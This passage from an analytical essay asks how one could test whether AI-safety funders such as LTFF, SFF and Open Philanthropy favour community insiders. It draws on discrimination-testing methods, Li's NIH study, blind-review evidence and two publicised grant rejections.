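The third and fourth rows are fairer if Bourgon and Soares withdrew, but even those figures may be too high, since other people on the track could have directed all of that money. A critic could still prefer the first row, arguing that the Freedom Track's recommenders were judging their own colleagues' organization. Serving in the same round is a kind of working relationship, but counting it would tie all twelve recommenders to MIRI.

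Funders that involve more people in each decision will also appear more conflicted. Suppose every decision-maker independently has a 5% chance of a tie to any given applicant. With n decision-makers, the chance of at least one tie is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each decision-maker independently had a 5% chance of a tie to a given recipient, the chance that at least one had a tie would be about 10% for two people, such as an investigator and one approver at Coefficient Giving, and 46% for SFF's twelve recommenders. SFF would look almost five times as conflicted even though its recommenders were no better connected, so it makes sense to report ties per pair of decision-maker and recipient as well as per grant. SFF's 2025 round had 12 recommenders and 88 recipients, which makes 1,056 such pairs, and a quarter of them involve an anonymous recommender.

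Each funder's records omit information needed to count these links. The main gap in Coefficient Giving's records is the investigator's name, which recent entries leave out. An older page, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), names the investigator for a $3.75 million grant, so a coder could compare that person's career with those of MIRI's leaders. LTFF's longer write-ups identify the manager who recommended a grant, but usually not who else voted or withdrew. SFF publishes totals for each track but not for each recommender. All three funders' records omit close friendships unless somebody chose to mention them.

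Funders could supply much of this information without revealing private details such as who is dating whom. A column in their grant lists could record whether a decision-maker had a material conflict of interest and whether that person disclosed it, worked with an independent reviewer or withdrew. Readers might still guess who was involved in the smallest teams, so those funders could publish yearly totals instead.

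## What an insider share can show about favouritism

Even a complete count of direct ties wouldn't show whether they changed any decisions. Favouritism means funding an insider over an outsider of equal merit because of the tie, so proving it requires some idea of how the funder would have treated the same proposal from a stranger. An insider share doesn't show this, because a share of 75% could come from a funder that favours its friends or from one that has never met any of its applicants.

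### Five explanations for a high share

The funders' explanation is that hardly anyone outside the two communities was working on catastrophic risk from AI. If so, the insider share should follow the make-up of the field. It should have been very high in 2017 and fallen since, as universities and governments took up the subject. The same fall should appear among funders with no roots in effective altruism. The share should also be lower in topics with many established academics, such as computer security, than in topics that rationalists largely started. If the share stayed at its 2017 level while many outsiders entered the field, that would count strongly against this explanation.

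Outsiders may also have been working on AI safety without applying for grants. In that case, those who did apply should succeed about as often as comparable insiders, and wider advertising should lower the insider share without any change in the funder's standard. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid for some outreach of this kind, giving $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan. About half of the roughly 40 guests were to be alignment researchers from Britain and the United States, and the rest were to come from the Japanese AI world. Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the grant, knew of very little earlier outreach to strong academic communities in Asia. Some of the Japanese guests later considered starting an alignment organization. But Parikh had found the Japanese guests harder to judge than the others, so even if outreach persuades more outsiders to apply, funders may still have trouble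 assessing them.

Favouritism can itself cause a shortage of outside applicants, because people may not apply to a funder they expect to turn them down. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love quotes the economist Danielle Li asking whether a researcher who expected bias would put effort into a good application. Li made a similar point in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), saying that students from outside a "clubby" field might never enter it. A reputation for favouring friends could therefore keep outsiders away even if it were false. For funders such as Coefficient Giving, whose staff find most grantees themselves, whom the staff approached matters more than who applied.

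Some people may be insiders only because the funders helped make them insiders. If there are many of them, coding people once, at their first grant, should give a much lower insider share than coding them again at each later grant. In March 2023, for example, LTFF approved $167,480 for four people who had begun working together in the MATS programme, which the fund had also supported. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, noted that none of them had an established research record, but strong references from two researchers, one of whom had been a MATS mentor, made him a lot more enthusiastic. A stranger to the community could have earned a similar reference by going through the programme.

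Funders and grantees may also simply agree about what matters. Someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity will prefer projects that address that danger, and effective altruists and rationalists probably propose more of them than others do. If funders choose projects on this basis, outsiders who share their priorities should do as well as insiders who share them, and insiders who disagree should usually be turned down. Not all of LTFF's grants fit this pattern. In 2023, Oliver Habryka recommended $220,000 for Alex Turner, despite disagreeing strongly with the direction of most of Turner's research. Habryka thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years, because Turner's results had shown that Habryka was at least partly wrong about how promising that direction was.

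Finally, funders may favour people they know. Of the five explanations, this is the only one in which an applicant's chances depend on a personal tie to the evaluator. If two equally committed effective altruists submitted equally good proposals, the one who had shared a house with the evaluator would have the better chance. That advantage should disappear when a stranger evaluates both. Recommenders on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) three tracks made very different choices in 2025, but the tracks also had different aims, so personal ties may not explain the differences.

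Favouritism is also hard to detect because evaluators have better information about people they know. When Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research, he had engaged relatively little with its central ideas and hadn't found anyone who could explain them straightforwardly. He relied on positive references and on Kosoy's contributions to online discussions. An equally good mathematician who took no part in those discussions would have lacked some of that evidence. Whether Kosoy's advantage was unfair depends on how good the evidence was. If evaluators learn something useful from knowing applicants, that knowledge should help strong applicants and hurt weak ones, whereas favouritism should help both.

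All five explanations could be partly true at once. The ratio of insider grants to outsider grants is the product of three other ratios:

insider grants / outsider grants = (insiders in the field / outsiders in the field) × (applications per insider / applications per outsider) × (insiders' success rate / outsiders' success rate)

Suppose insiders get 75% of the grants, or three for every one that goes to outsiders. Insiders could make up 60% of the field (1.5 for every outsider), apply twice as often as outsiders and succeed equally often. Or they could make up half the field and apply as often as outsiders, but succeed three times as often. The insider share is the same in both cases, but a critic has much more to investigate in the second. Even knowing all three ratios (field size, application rate and success rate) wouldn't let a critic separate shared priorities from favouritism, since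 either could raise insiders' success rate.

### Why the applicant pool decides the matter

None of the three funders publishes its applicants' community ties, but an example using LTFF's totals shows how much that information matters. Bergal and colleagues report 327 paid grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and an acceptance rate of 37.4%, which implies about 874 applications. Suppose 245 of the grants, or 75%, went to insiders. That number is hypothetical, as is every figure in the table below.

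| Insiders' share of applications | Insider applications | Insiders' success rate | Outsider applications | Outsiders' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 437 | 56% | 437 | 19% |
| 75% | 656 | 37% | 218 | 38% |
| 85% | 743 | 33% | 131 | 63% |

Insiders get 75% of the grants in every row, but how their success rate compares with outsiders' depends on their share of the applications. If they submit half, they succeed three times as often as outsiders, and the fund has a large gap to explain. If they submit three-quarters, the two rates are equal apart from rounding. If they submit 85%, outsiders succeed almost twice as often, and a critic could just as easily accuse the fund of favouring outsiders.

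The total of 874 is rough. Some accepted applications never lead to a payment. For the following 11 months, Zhang and colleagues count 159 accepted applications but only 141 paid grants. LTFF also reported receiving an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, which would come to nearly 1,200 for the whole period. But the total cancels out of the ratio between the two success rates, which depends only on the insiders' share of the grants and their share of the applications.

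The researcher's choice of which applications to count matters more. Without desk rejections, the acceptance rate was 50.0%, which implies about 654 fully evaluated applications and 220 desk rejections. If half of all applications came from outsiders, including all 220 desk rejections, outsiders would have submitted only 217 of the fully evaluated applications, and their success rate would be 38% instead of 19%. If those 220 applicants misunderstood what the fund pays for, 38% is the fairer figure. But if managers dismissed good proposals because they didn't recognize the names, leaving out the desk rejections would hide the favouritism the critic is looking for.

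Economists call a comparison of success rates a benchmark test. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, explain that this test can mislead if the researcher hasn't adjusted for every relevant difference between the groups. Equal success rates therefore don't prove that a funder is fair.

In the row where insiders submit 75% of the applications, if only unusually strong outsiders apply, 131 of their 218 applications might deserve funding, compared with 196 of the insiders' 656. A fund that chose on merit alone would support those 327 applications. With equal success rates, it would support 82 from outsiders and 245 from insiders, so 49 deserving outsiders would lose grants to 49 weaker insiders. If the outsiders' applications were weaker on average, however, a large gap in success rates could be fair.

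A researcher could compare only applicants with similar records, but in AI safety many of those records come from inside the community. Someone who matched applicants by their experience in the field might count a place at MATS only as merit, when it was also a tie to the community.

### Whether funded insiders do worse

The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for bias by looking at what happens after the decision. If a bank's Black borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, for example, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe Black applicants. For grants, this outcome test would compare the weakest insiders who got money with the weakest outsiders who did. If the insiders did worse, the funder had probably set a lower bar for them.

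A test for favouritism has to compare the weakest funded projects in each group, because averages also depend on how good the strongest are. Suppose a funder supports three insiders whose projects have a 90%, 90% and 40% chance of success, and three outsiders whose projects each have a 60% chance. It turns down another outsider whose project has a 55% chance. The funded projects average 73% for insiders and 60% for outsiders, so insiders seem to have faced the higher bar. In fact they faced a lower one, since the funder accepted an insider's project with a 40% chance of success and rejected an outsider's with a 55% chance.

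Averages can also suggest a double standard where there isn't one. In an example from Gaebler and Goel, a bank lends to everyone who has at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and those in the other 64%, because the first group has more very safe applicants. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) used 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina to show that it can produce misleading results in practice. They addressed this by estimating the bar applied to each group together with the group's spread of risk.

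LTFF could identify its weakest successful applications, because its managers score applications. After the managers raised their standard at the end of 2022, the fund estimated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new one. Those grants are good candidates for an outcome test, which would compare how insiders' and outsiders' projects turned out. If the two groups had similar scores but the insiders' projects did worse, managers had probably scored insiders too generously.

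There may be too few such grants to give a clear answer, though. Even if 28% of all 327 grants were borderline and three-quarters of those went to insiders, a researcher would have only 69 insiders and 23 outsiders to compare. If about half of the projects in each group succeeded, chance could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups' success rates.

Gaebler and Goel proved that acceptance rates and outcomes can together support a conclusion that neither supports alone. If a fund accepts a smaller fraction of outsiders than of insiders, and the outsiders it accepts do better on average, then outsiders must have faced a higher bar. The proof assumes that one group is consistently stronger, meaning that the proportion of insiders among applicants either always rises or always falls as applicants' estimated chance of success rises.

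If insiders are the stronger group, an equal bar could explain why the fund accepts a larger fraction of them, but the accepted insiders would then also do better than the accepted outsiders. They do worse, so their bar must have been lower. If outsiders are the stronger group, an equal bar could explain their better results, but the fund would then also accept a larger fraction of them. It accepts a smaller fraction, so the bar must again have been lower for insiders.

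The assumption can fail when one group is easier to judge than the other, which is likely here because grantmakers know insiders better. Gaebler and Goel describe a bank that applies the same 50% bar to everyone but lends to 50% of one group and 38% of another. Borrowers in the second group repay slightly more often, 67% of the time compared with 62%. The lower lending rate and the higher repayment rate both make it look as if the bank held the second group to a higher standard, though it did not. The second group was easier to judge, so the same error in grantmaking would make it look as if insiders were held to a higher standard. A researcher who found the opposite pattern, with insiders funded more often but succeeding less often, would have better reason to trust it.

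All of these tests require knowing whether a grant worked. A bank can see whether a borrower has repaid, but nobody can observe whether a research grant made an AI catastrophe less likely. One LTFF manager suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were very hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly have to rely on their judgement.

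Simpler measures have other problems. Citation counts miss most policy work. Whether a grantee still works in AI safety two years later depends partly on further grants, so a funder could make its friends look successful by continuing to pay them.

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) tried to find out how early recipients had done, using only public information. Ozzie Gooen, who had received a grant from the fund in 2019, suggested the project. Sempere kept the assessments of individual grantees private, partly because they were fairly speculative and a mistaken one could do disproportionate harm. In 2023, the fund's managers said they were trying to arrange external evaluations, though probably by groups within the broader effective-altruist world, because those groups know the work. Such evaluators may share the managers' blind spots about who is promising, but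 complete outsiders may not see why a technical result matters.

### Separating knowledge from bias

A study of medical research grants offers a model for separating evaluators' knowledge from their favouritism. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) studied 93,558 applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees of scientists score these applications. Li counted a committee member as connected to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

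Good scientists get more citations, so simply comparing connected and unconnected applicants would not separate the effect of connections from that of quality. Li instead compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of NIH committee members but by different numbers of permanent ones. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members, partly because they do more of the initial reviews, but the two groups have similar scientific records.

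Li also needed to measure the quality of applications that failed. Scientists often apply for these grants with nearly finished research, and many publish it even if NIH turns them down. Li matched each application to papers the same scientist published on the same topic within a year of the review, and counted citations of those papers. The grant was very unlikely to have paid for work published that soon.

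Without its control variables, Li's main equation is roughly:

chance of funding = a + b × connection + c × quality + d × (connection × quality)

If b is positive, a connection helps applicants regardless of the quality of their work, which Li interprets as bias. If d is positive, committees respond more strongly to quality when a connected member is present, which Li interprets as expertise.

Li found both bias and expertise. Through bias alone, each additional connected permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about half a percentage point, from an average of 21.4%. An increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation would have the same effect. But committees also responded over 50% more strongly to quality when an applicant had a connected permanent member. Li estimated that treating connected applicants as strangers would have lowered the quality of the research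 NIH funded by 2% to 3%, as measured by publications and citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

This supports the funders' argument that knowing a field well helps people choose grants, but it also shows that well-informed evaluators can be biased. NIH's rules barred applicants' co-authors, advisers and colleagues from taking part, so Li measured the effect of shared research interests, and the result doesn't show what happens when evaluators judge their friends. An evaluator who has lived with an applicant might feel more loyalty to them, and know less about the proposal, than one who has used the applicant's research.

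A similar study of LTFF would need the rejected applications, the names of the managers who scored each one, and a measure of quality for projects that never got money. The quality measure would probably be the hardest part, because someone who wants a stipend to start doing research usually has no nearly finished paper to judge.

Funders could also test the effect of names directly. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, assigned each of 657 submissions to a neuroscience conference to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Hiding the names reduced the scoring gap between students and more senior authors by over 60%. Five years later, the papers that the blinded reviewers would have chosen had done about as well as those the other reviewers would have chosen, so in this setting, knowing the names gave reviewers little useful information. Hiding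 names would be harder for LTFF's stipends, since many of them depend on a judgement of the applicant, but it could work for projects with a detailed plan.

Uchida's results also suggest why an outcome test alone can't establish favouritism. Part of the students' disadvantage came from reviewers' mistaken beliefs about the quality of their papers, and much of it from other goals, such as wanting good talks. Similarly, a stranger could lose a grant because the grantmaker mistakenly underrates them or because it prefers friends. Better information could correct the mistake but would do little about the preference.

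### What one refusal can prove

The funders don't publish their rejections, so the evidence about unsuccessful applicants mostly comes from the applicants themselves. Two of Open Philanthropy's rejections became public in June 2025. It had turned down Jason Green-Lowe's lobbying group, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), and a project proposed by a senior director at the Brookings Institution, a long-established Washington think tank.

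CAIP looks more like an insider than an outsider, since Green-Lowe considered himself part of the effective-altruist movement. When Open Philanthropy turned CAIP down, it praised the group's thinking on policy but said CAIP didn't meet its especially high bar for lobbying groups. It explained that donors' money for such groups is scarce, partly because gifts to them get less favourable tax treatment.

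CAIP's rejection shows that ties to the community don't guarantee a grant. It also fits the idea that funders support the kinds of work they value, and Green-Lowe blamed a preference for research over advocacy. But it doesn't rule out favouritism within the community, since the money could have gone to researchers with closer ties to the funders' staff. The best comparison would be with a similar group that won a grant. Open Philanthropy funded another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, so it hadn't ruled out advocacy altogether, but outsiders can't compare the two applications.

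The other four funders may not have decided independently to refuse CAIP. One SFF recommender told CAIP that they weren't a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people there. If other funders consulted the same people, five refusals are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

The Brookings director is closer to the outsider that critics have in mind. The director had more than 15 years' experience as a public advocate and spent several weeks negotiating with Open Philanthropy over an AI safety communications project. Open Philanthropy then turned the project down without a detailed explanation. The director's career suggests an outsider, but Geoffrey Irving's CV did too, so it isn't conclusive. A strong record in advocacy also doesn't show that this project was worth funding. The lack of explanation isn't evidence of favouritism either, because Green-Lowe complained about vague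 feedback despite CAIP's ties.

Open Philanthropy's published criteria for AI governance grants include strategic judgement and awareness of risks. These are easier to assess in people the grantmakers already know, so the criteria may still put strangers at a disadvantage.

A rough calculation shows how little one refusal should change anyone's mind about favouritism. Suppose a fair funder refuses 63% of applicants from each group, and a funder that favours insiders refuses 81% of outsiders and 44% of insiders, as in the first row of the table. Someone who starts out thinking the two kinds of funder are equally likely should raise the probability of favouritism from 50% to 56% after hearing about one rejected outsider, or lower it to 41% after hearing about one rejected insider. Hearing about both should lower it only to 47%.

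Even these small changes depend on rejections becoming public at random. Applicants who feel wronged are more likely to speak up than outsiders who received grants, so critics could collect many such stories even about a fair funder.
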